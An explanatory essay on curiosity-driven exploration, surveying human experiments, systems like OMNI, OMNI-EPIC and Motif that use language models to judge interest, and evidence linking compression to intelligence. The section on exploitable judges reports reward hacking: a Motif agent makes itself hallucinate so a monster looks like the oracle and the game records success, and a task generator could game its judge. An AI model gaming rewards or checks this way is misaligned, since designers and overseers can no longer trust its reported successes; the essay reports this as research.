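*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) inspired Hou and colleagues' reward for progress. The study analyzed data from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family to learn about, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

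In the easiest family, a single feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined the answer. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and in a third the answer depended on two features together. The food preferences in the last family were random, so that family served as the noisy TV.

Everyone practiced each family 15 times and then had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. The table shows how each group divided its turns. An even split would be 25% per family.

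| Family | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Players with a goal spent more turns on the random family than on any other, while players without a goal neither sought it nor clearly avoided it. Trying to learn the random family was reasonable at first, since the instructions covered all four families and players did worst on that one. But the preference lasted throughout the game. Having a goal still helped overall, as 88 players with a goal mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 without one.

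To find out what guided each player, Ten and colleagues gave every family a score,

$$U = w_{\text{PC}} \cdot \text{PC} + w_{\text{LP}} \cdot \text{LP}.$$

PC (percent correct) is the player's success rate over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP (learning progress) is the difference in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The model assumes that players usually pick families with higher scores. The researchers found the weights that best matched each player's choices, leaving out 17 people who had not mastered any family.

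They compared models with a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower scores are better. The model with both terms averaged 492, and random choice averaged 693. The model with both terms fit better than models with only competence or only progress for 71% of the players with a goal and 74% of those without. For about 40% of players, though, it did not beat the next-best model by even two points.

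These fits do not measure what share of people's choices is due to competence and what share is due to progress, but the weights give a rough idea. Players with a goal had an average competence weight of −0.23, so they tended to pick families they were bad at. The average for the others was 0.26, so they tended to pick families they were good at. The average progress weights were much smaller, 0.06 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of over 0.6 in each group. Both averages are less than two standard errors above zero, and many players probably had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families where they were making progress. The study is therefore good evidence that progress affects individual people's choices, but weak evidence that people generally seek it.

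The measure of progress is also very noisy. With the random family, luck alone typically makes the two parts of a 15-turn window differ by about 20 percentage points. A player who trusted such short-term changes would often think they were improving at an impossible task.

Ten and colleagues also compared players whose choices depended mainly on progress with players who mainly sought out low success rates. Of the progress-driven players, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. Following progress may have helped by keeping them away from the random family. But anyone who keeps choosing a difficult family until they master it also makes progress on it along the way, so success could have made some players look progress-driven.

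Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved on, their choice of the next environment depended on both the progress they expected and how new it looked. These results are averages, and individuals vary widely in how much they explore, as *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* notes.

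### A noisy television for people

The most direct human version of the noisy TV is in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). People clicked through a network of images in search of one that paid money. A fixed sequence of choices led to that image. A side branch led to a set of 50 images, where two of the three buttons always brought up another image at random and the third led back out.

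Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was set up so that each person would almost certainly find the same one every time. People who had found the 2-franc prize therefore had a reason to keep looking for a better one, unlike those who had found the 4-franc prize.

Of the 57 people analyzed, those with the 2-franc prize spent the most time among the random images, and their searches got no shorter over the remaining rounds. Some people with the 4-franc prize also kept visiting the random images. Getting lost does not explain these visits, because afterwards 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path to the prize and most of the others could draw much of it.

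The researchers simulated agents with different intrinsic rewards and fitted each agent to these choices. For most people, an agent that sought rarely seen images matched their choices better than agents that sought information gain or surprise. By the last round, it predicted over 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect learning progress to do no better than information gain, because both fade as a learner runs out of things to learn.

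This is a serious problem for the claim that compression progress mainly drives human exploration, but not a decisive one, because the participants were looking for money and had good reason to believe better prizes existed. The winning model also has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe it as a summary of the data rather than a confirmed account of how people think.

In both adult experiments, the people with the strongest outside reason to search spent the most time on the noise. A person who expects there to be an answer may keep looking long after they have stopped learning, whether or not curiosity alone would have kept them there.

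### Other explanations of curiosity

People are also curious about facts that don't help them compress what they know. The answer to a trivia question about a mountain's height is an arbitrary number, and learning it rarely simplifies anything else the person remembers. Information gain can explain this curiosity because the answer changes the person's beliefs, but compression progress has more trouble explaining it.

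In George Loewenstein's "information gap" theory, people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. This is a simpler explanation of curiosity about trivia, and *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes it alongside its rivals. Other psychologists add that people must expect to be able to learn the answer. All three accounts could predict interest in a family that a player in Ten's game was beginning to understand. Their predictions differ more when someone notices a gap but hasn't yet made any progress.

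*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* finds that expected effort does not affect how curious people are. This poses a problem for Schmidhuber's theory, in which an agent loses interest in a pattern if learning it takes more effort than learning something else. He could reply that people may be equally curious about an easy and a difficult question but still choose to pursue the easy one.

Fifty-two of the players without a goal mastered every learnable family of monsters, though this earned them no extra money and was of no use to them outside the game. This suggests that people don't seek knowledge only because it is useful. But the players had agreed to complete 250 turns for a dollar, so they may have just picked the least boring way to do it.

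Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should pay attention to any change in performance, including declines, as the MAGELLAN agent does. They say new experiments are needed to tell the versions of learning progress apart.

Gambling is harder for Schmidhuber's theory to explain than trivia. Each spin of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets carries about 5.2 bits of surprise, and a player who knows the odds learns nothing from it. Schmidhuber can attribute the appeal to money, which his theory treats as an external reward, but that would not explain the behavior of anyone who enjoys watching random outcomes with nothing at stake. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their participants' behavior to endless scrolling on social media, where each swipe brings something new.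 But new videos can also teach people things, so scrolling is not clear evidence that people like noise.

### Beauty, complexity and repetition

*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* notes that adults tend to prefer images of medium complexity. Ten and colleagues suggest that a drive for learning progress could underlie such preferences, since very simple things leave nothing to learn and very complex ones may be too hard. But a single rating of each image cannot distinguish such a drive from a plain taste for medium complexity. Compressed file size does not help, because it stays the same while a viewer learns.

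Repetition can separate the explanations. Suppose a listener hears the same melody five times and needs fewer bits to store it after each hearing.

| Hearing | Bits needed afterwards | Bits saved since the last hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | – |
| 2 | 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 240 | 60 |
| 4 | 220 | 20 |
| 5 | 215 | 5 |

If people like a fixed level of complexity in a melody, they should like the same melody equally at every hearing, because the notes do not change. Schmidhuber's theory predicts instead that the melody will seem more and more beautiful, while interest will be highest at the second hearing and then fade. Researchers would therefore have to ask listeners both how beautiful the melody is and how much they want to hear it again. They would also have to test how well listeners can predict the next note, to measure learning separately from pleasure.

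A third possibility is that people like medium surprise relative to what they already know, as Kidd's infants seemed to. This also predicts that a melody will become boring, so a fall in interest would not confirm Schmidhuber's theory. A better test would use a melody with some random notes. These would keep it moderately surprising forever, but the listener would stop making progress after learning the rest.

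Schmidhuber's theory has difficulty explaining why people replay favorite songs, because in the theory only compression progress produces intrinsic reward. Calling a favorite song beautiful but no longer interesting does not explain why a listener plays it again instead of a new one. If the pleasure comes from something outside the theory, compression progress explains only part of why people listen to music.

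## Experiments that let foundation models judge what is interesting

An agent rewarded for learning progress can avoid noise and still waste time on trivial variations of a task. A robot that has learned to kick a ball into a goal can next practice hitting a spot slightly to the left, then one slightly above that, and it makes a little progress on each new spot that takes a little practice. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. This agent is learning, unlike one watching static, so a noise filter would not stop it.

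Zhang and colleagues doubt that a hand-written formula can separate worthwhile tasks from trivial ones, because optimizing such formulas has often led to unwanted behavior. They instead use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad, mostly human-made data, to judge the tasks. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may reproduce the distinction even if nobody can define it.

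### A veto on top of learning progress

OMNI starts by measuring learning progress. For each task, the system keeps a recent average and a slower average of the agent's success rate, both relative to an agent that acts at random. Learning progress is then

$$\mathrm{LP} = \left| f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}) \right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.1 + 0.8\,p}.$$

The function $f$ gives more weight to improvements on tasks that the agent usually fails. A rise in success rate from 5% to 10% counts about 25 times as much as a rise from 85% to 90%. Like MAGELLAN, OMNI counts forgetting as well as improvement.

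The system then uses a language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and prompts the model to identify which other tasks would be boring for an agent that can already do that one. It repeats this with the unlabeled task that has the next-highest success rate until every task has a label. When the system chooses what the agent will practice, it gives boring tasks a thousandth of their usual weight.

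Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress. Learning progress alone would give the boring tasks 86% of the practice. With the filter, their combined weight is $90 \times 0.001 = 0.09$ against 15 for the interesting tasks, so the boring tasks get 0.6% of the practice. This weighting resembles Looks's weighted compression progress, except that a language model sets the weights.

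### Gains in three environments

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. The researchers chose 15 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They then added 90 repeats, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks that combine up to five instructions, such as opening a door and picking up an object.

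The third was AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks throughout training and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had succeeded.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. The success rate threshold for counting a task as learned was 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
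|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, including repeats | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 chosen tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the OMNI agent practiced the repeats much less than the agent that followed progress alone, yet it learned roughly 68 of them, compared with roughly 46 for the other agent. Skill at collecting one piece of wood evidently carries over to collecting seven, which means that much of the other agent's practice on repeats was wasted.

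These results are good evidence that a sensible filter helps, but weaker evidence that the language model's own judgment made the filter sensible. The researchers decided in advance that repeats were boring, and their Crafter prompt included three worked examples that labeled repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. A filter they wrote by hand did about as well as the language model, as did a program that grouped tasks with similar descriptions.

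The language model clearly outperformed the grouping program when the researchers added combined tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The program can wrongly classify a long description as a new kind of task, even if the agent can already do both parts. With combined tasks included, the agent learned 96 tasks with OMNI and 67 with progress alone.

OMNI's lead is largest in the kitchen, but much of it may come from easier tasks. The progress-only agent had to choose among random tasks with up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. The researchers asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and it suggested ones like picking up a knife. They also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled, so the three numbers are counts of different tasks.

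### Environments written in code

The tasks in OMNI took place in worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too. Their system repeats five steps:

1. A language model reads about similar tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed, and proposes a new one.
2. The model writes Python code for the environment, the reward and a check for success.
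3. A second model compares the new task with the ten most similar old ones and discards it if it seems boring.
4. The robot practices the task by reinforcement learning, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
5. The system records the success or failure in an archive, which it uses for later proposals.

The robot can move, turn and jump. In a long run, the researchers skipped training and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. The system started from three simple tasks and invented others, such as playing ball games, searching a two-story building and cleaning up a construction site. In a shorter run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second model discarded only one task.

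To test whether selecting for interest helped, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for interesting tasks from the prompt and skipped the third step. The tasks became less varied, and the system made less progress. Their measure of progress counts new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves and that a foundation model judges interesting. This measure is circular because the full system was built to produce tasks that a foundation model judges interesting, but the full system also scored higher on an older measure that doesn't require tasks to be interesting.

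Despite its name, the reduced system "Learning Progress Only" doesn't measure learning progress the way OMNI does. It only shows the language model which tasks the robot has learned or failed and prompts it for one the robot could learn next. The comparison therefore can't show that a model's judgment adds anything to a measured rate of learning.

Another test dropped the request for *learnable* tasks but kept the request for interesting ones. The robot learned nothing in the single reported run. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's judgment of what is interesting is not enough, and that tasks must also be ones the learner can manage.

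In the human study, fifty participants watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. If the participants were usually right, the archive contains quite a few errors about what the robot can do.

### Preferences turned into rewards

A language model can also supply the reward itself. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried this in NetHack, a dungeon game that sometimes displays short messages such as "The door opens." They gave pairs of messages to Llama 2 and asked which was better. A small network then learned a score $r$ for each message, so that the probability of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ is

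$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}}.$$

A message that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. While playing, the agent receives the score of each message as a reward, unless the score is too low. The reward shrinks each time the same message appears in a game, so the agent can't earn much reward by repeatedly opening and closing one door.

Unlike compression progress, this reward does not depend on whether the agent is learning. An agent that has opened thousands of doors still gets the full reward for the first one in each new game.

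An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored more game points than an agent trained directly on the points. The agent trained on points went down into the dungeon too quickly and met monsters it could not handle, while the Motif agent lived longer and killed more monsters. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favors events that tend to lead to discoveries, so the agent earns a reward for opening a door before it has found anything on the other side.

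People can partly control what the agent seeks by changing the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that collect gold, the resulting agent collected about twice as much as one trained without that instruction.

ELLM (Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals. Klissarov and colleagues describe the agent's reward as depending on how closely a caption of its observations matches the goal description. Zhang and colleagues point out that OMNI, unlike ELLM, takes the agent's past successes into account. In Intelligent Go-Explore (2024), a foundation model chooses which previously reached state the agent should return to and explore from.

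### Research ideas and expert ratings

Automated research raises the same problem, because a system that can generate thousands of ideas needs a way to choose among them. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe the SciMuse project, in which more than 100 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. The project collected over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

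This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that interest is hard to capture in a formula. It also makes a model's judgments hard to check without asking more experts. Researchers could use the ratings as a check by testing whether a language model ranks the same ideas in the same order.

Psychologists often describe interest as a response to things that seem new or complex but also possible to understand. That is close to Schmidhuber's idea of a pattern that is new but learnable. It is even closer to Herrmann and Schmidhuber's expected future progress, because a scientist has to judge whether an idea can be understood before doing the work of understanding it.

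Researchers have also begun to use language models to judge whether ideas and findings are new. Krenn and Champion warn that this biases the judgments towards one particular concept of novelty. If the same model both proposes an idea and rates it, the bias could affect both steps, and a high rating would be weak evidence that the idea is new.

Chef Watson, an older system that IBM built in 2013, used human ratings more directly. It invented recipes and measured the novelty of each one by how much it would change the distribution of known recipes, which is a form of information gain. It used a database of human ratings to estimate how pleasant each recipe would taste. Chefs judged many of the results to be both new and pleasant. Like OMNI, Chef Watson combined a measure based on learning with data from people.

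### Learners that differ from people

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. In their view, it relies on predicting what a human would want to learn next, and a machine with a different design and different knowledge might learn most from something else. They add that today's language models have no special ability to predict what they themselves could still learn to compress. In OMNI, the model also judges tasks for a separate, much smaller network rather than for itself.

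In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the Crafter tasks extra names, so that "gather wood" meant the same as "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled the synonyms boring, as most people would. But the agent didn't know English, so it had to learn each name separately. Across all the tasks, OMNI lost nearly all of its advantage, learning 307 compared with 302 for learning progress alone.

When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, GPT-3 changed its answers and the agent learned 393 tasks. So a model can adjust its judgments for an unusual learner if someone describes the learner correctly, but this helps less when nobody knows how the learner differs from a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the model the agent's results. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 inferred from different success rates that the synonyms were worth practicing.

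Without such a correction, the agent's learning progress can hardly offset a mistaken judgment, because a task wrongly labeled boring loses 99.9% of its weight however fast the agent is improving at it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider it possible that all general intelligences will eventually find the same things interesting, but they see no reason to assume that current language models are already close. They are most concerned about subjects that people have never explored, where a model trained on human writing may not be able to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

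Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful, and think a model's judgments could extend well beyond human data if it can consult a growing archive of discoveries, though they leave this for future research. They searched online for the environments their system had written and found no copies, but an environment with new details can still be a very familiar kind of game. Their prompt encourages the model to draw on real-world tasks and video games, and the results include soccer, rolling logs and platforms above lava.

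### Judges that agents can exploit

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimizes against it. They think that if they trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, its ratings might eventually become unreliable. They propose to keep correcting the model with human feedback.

Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC tests this danger much, because neither trains the task generator to get its tasks approved. In OMNI-EPIC, approval would probably be easy to get, because the judge's prompt says a task can count as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions, one of which is being fun to watch. A generator trained on the judge's verdicts might learn to keep adding lava to the same obstacle course.

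Motif trains an agent on a model's preferences. In one NetHack task, the agent earns a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The Motif agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the oracle and the game recorded a success.

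This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in which an agent replaces its observations with ones that satisfy its goal. Here, however, the agent exploited the game's reward for finding the oracle, not Llama 2's preferences. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues think the agent learned survival skills from the preferences and then used those skills to cheat. They call this "misalignment by composition" because the problem arose only when the two rewards were combined.

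A slightly reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down and looked for the real oracle. It would have been very hard to predict from the prompts which one would lead to cheating.

### Human taste in the measure

Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, may be less vulnerable to trivial variants of a task than the practical measure used in these experiments. OMNI measures learning progress by success rates on separate tasks, so "collect 6 wood" and "collect 7 wood" can each show progress. A learner that compressed its experience well could describe all such tasks with one rule and a number. Once it had the rule, another variant would yield almost no further compression.

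But Yudkowsky's key-revealing machine would endlessly attract an agent that seeks compression progress, because it lets the agent keep saving bits long after the machine's principle is familiar. A language model could probably recognize the machine as repetitive and veto it because people find such repetition dull, a human judgment that the agent's bit counts don't capture.

The prompts in OMNI-EPIC explicitly request tasks that are "useful according to humans" and that fit human values and ethics. This may well be an advantage in a machine that has to work for people, but a designer who adds a judge that applies human standards has given up the claim that one value-free measure of interest applies to every intelligence.

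## Measurements linking compression to intelligence

A single measure of interest for every intelligence would be easier to defend if all intelligence could be reduced to compression. In the strong form of this thesis, intelligence is compression, and a mind does everything it does well by finding short descriptions of its experience. In the weak form, systems that compress well tend to be good at many things. Even if true, neither of these factual claims would settle whether compression is worth valuing.

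### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The thesis comes from a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. His predictor uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of each possible next symbol is proportional to the total weight of the programs that predict it. After 0101010101, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs longer programs that continue differently, so 0 is more probable than 1.

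If a program of $k$ bits describes the process that generates the data, storing the data with Solomonoff's forecasts takes, on average, at most about $k$ bits more than storing it with the true probabilities, however long the data runs. This holds for any computable process. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish.

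Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards. His ideal agent, AIXI, weights programs in the same way, calculates the reward each plan would earn under each program, and takes the first step of the best plan. AIXI contains a planner and a goal as well as an ideal compressor. Hutter and Shane Legg later defined intelligence as the reward an agent can earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Under that definition, compression is a means to intelligence, so even this theory does not support the strong form.

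### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 2006 Hutter launched a prize to encourage AI research through compression. Contestants now have to compress the first billion bytes of a particular version of English Wikipedia without losing any data. Their score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, so nobody can gain by storing the text inside the program. The rules limit running time and memory, and winners must publish their source code. Each one percent improvement on the record earns 5,000 euros.

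The organizers argue that a good text compressor needs knowledge of the world. For example, knowing some physics helps it give a high probability to the last word of "water freezes at zero degrees Celsius and boils at a hundred". They consider compressing text as hard as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

In July 2026 a program called fx2-cmix-T brought the record down to 100,424,672 bytes, about 10% of the original file's size. It beat a five-day-old record by 7.5%, about as much as contestants had improved it in the previous seven years.

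Llama 2's 8.9% on the same amount of Wikipedia looks better only because it leaves out the size of the model's parameters. When they are counted, fx2-cmix-T compresses this text far better. If intelligence were compression, fx2-cmix-T should therefore be the more intelligent of the two, but it can only compress and decompress files, whereas Llama 2 can answer questions, translate and write simple programs.

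A defender of the strong form can reply that the contest is a poor test because contestants spend years tuning their programs to one file, so some of the intelligence in a winning entry belongs to its programmer. Text that neither the program nor the programmer has seen would be a fairer test, and most of the later studies use such text.

### Images, sound and the size of the model

Delétang and colleagues, who ran the Llama 2 test, also tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. They gave it pieces of images and recorded speech, converted to text characters. Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. A model that had learned to predict writing could evidently find patterns in very different data,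 which fits the idea that compression and general ability are related.

These percentages don't include the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each test used about one gigabyte of data. Switching from PNG to Chinchilla would save about 15 percentage points on images, so the space saved would exceed the size of the model only after about 930 gigabytes of images.

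The size of a model's parameters matters much less when we count the data it trained on. Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, about 0.2% of the roughly eight terabytes of text (two trillion tokens) it trained on.

### Bits per character and benchmark scores

The best-known test of the weak form is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they also measured how many bits per character the models needed to compress recent text of the same kind (web pages, code or mathematics papers). In all three areas, the average score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was about −0.95, so differences in compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

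Part of this relationship is nearly automatic, because some of the benchmarks give a model a point if it assigns a higher probability to the right continuation of a passage than to the wrong ones, which is close to what compression measures. That doesn't apply to the coding tests, where a model has to write a working program. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants.

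### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies had mostly kept such measurements of their best models secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is a model's average code length per token (piece of text), using natural logarithms instead of base 2, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits per token. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at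 about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Such small changes could matter so much because many tokens in computer code are easy to guess, and understanding may matter for only a few. If one token in a hundred depends on understanding the program, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.04. The loss would fall just as much if the model became about 4% better at guessing every token, including brackets and spaces. We can't tell from the average which of these happened. Yudkowsky makes a related point, in a remark included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

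*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

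Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of models' abilities, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no matching speedup in general ability, though one would be expected if loss and ability were tightly linked. Three METR researchers suggest that scores can rise even when loss barely moves, because models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and benchmarks allow them to write at length. They have not tested this hypothesis.

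The sudden change in the loss may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the research from those years at once. Anthropic's loss curve gives this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is less clear.

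Some of the flat stretch could be an artifact of how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens and an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. If a new model divides the same passage into 240 longer tokens and compresses it equally well, the total is still 225, but the average rises to 0.94 and the model looks worse. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring bits per character.

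### Models with the same loss and different abilities

A base model usually goes through reinforcement learning before release, which can greatly improve its ability to solve problems. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan points out in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the reply's figures, which compare loss with a score for overall ability.

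| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. Their losses are almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

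These figures don't quite show that a model can become more capable without compressing better, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured the loss before reinforcement learning began. To show that, we would need to know how well the finished models compress. OpenAI has reported that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so reasoning seems to help a model solve problems without helping it predict text it didn't write.

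It is less clear how broad the gains from reinforcement learning are. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up around the time companies began to use reinforcement learning more heavily. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which came from a test where models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on this kind of task. If so, some of the gains are in particular skills, and loss may track *general* ability better than the table implies.

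Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the most careful attempt to separate loss from other sources of ability. He tested 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and release dates between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokenization. He then predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from that model's release date and its base model's loss.

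These two numbers together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast. With only 19 models, that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for web text, code and a mixture of other data, so OpenAI's choice of code probably doesn't distort its curve very much.

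Lower loss still accompanies greater ability in some cases. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than its predecessors.

Ivanov also describes an extreme case in which a model's loss doesn't reflect its ability. A hypothetical model can do anything except write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its loss on ordinary writing is infinite. Measured by compression, it would be the worst possible model, even though lacking one letter would hardly limit what it could do.

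### Learning speed and the choice of what to observe

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and how much experience it has had. He objects to judging intelligence by skill because enough practice or built-in knowledge can make a system very skilled at almost any task while leaving it poor at learning new ones. Two models that reach the same loss compress equally well, but if one needed ten times as much text to get there, Chollet would call it less intelligent.

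Counting bits differently can partly address this objection. If the receiver retrains the model from scratch instead of storing its parameters, the total includes the extra bits from early in training. Finzi and colleagues use these extra bits to estimate epiplexity. Of two models that end at the same loss, the one that learns faster then has the smaller total. Published loss figures give only the final level, so they don't show how quickly a model learned. Even the full total would measure only how quickly a model learns to predict text, while Chollet's definition covers a wide range of tasks.

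Compression also leaves out the choice of what to observe. Suppose a ship's log shows a barometer's needle falling before every storm. A compressor can save bits by using the needle to predict storms, and it saves just as many whether its model treats the needle as the cause of storms or low air pressure as the cause of both. Compressing the log, however well, can't show which is right, but a sailor can find out by pushing the needle down and seeing whether the weather changes.

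This matters less for language models because people have written down the results of many experiments. A model can learn from the text that barometer needles don't cause storms. But somebody had to think of each experiment, and low loss on existing text doesn't measure that ability. This is also why AIXI needs a planner and Schmidhuber's agent needs a controller.

### What a correlation across models supports

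The correlation of −0.95 could arise because model size and training data improve both compression and benchmark scores. Larger models trained on more data get better at almost everything. Across a large group of models, skill at translating Finnish would probably correlate strongly with skill at arithmetic, even though arithmetic is not a kind of translation.

Some of the evidence is stronger than a correlation, however. During pretraining, developers train a model only to predict text, yet it gains broad abilities that they did not train for separately. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that this objective may have been so successful because learning and compression are closely connected. The model's broad abilities are good evidence that learning to compress a vast amount of human writing is an effective way to produce general ability, but they don't show that general ability consists of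 compression or that there is no other way to produce it.

The choice of text as the data to compress probably matters a lot too. People write down arguments, proofs and repair instructions, so a model that predicts writing well has to learn some of what they know. A model that learned to compress weather measurements equally well would presumably become good at forecasting weather but little else.

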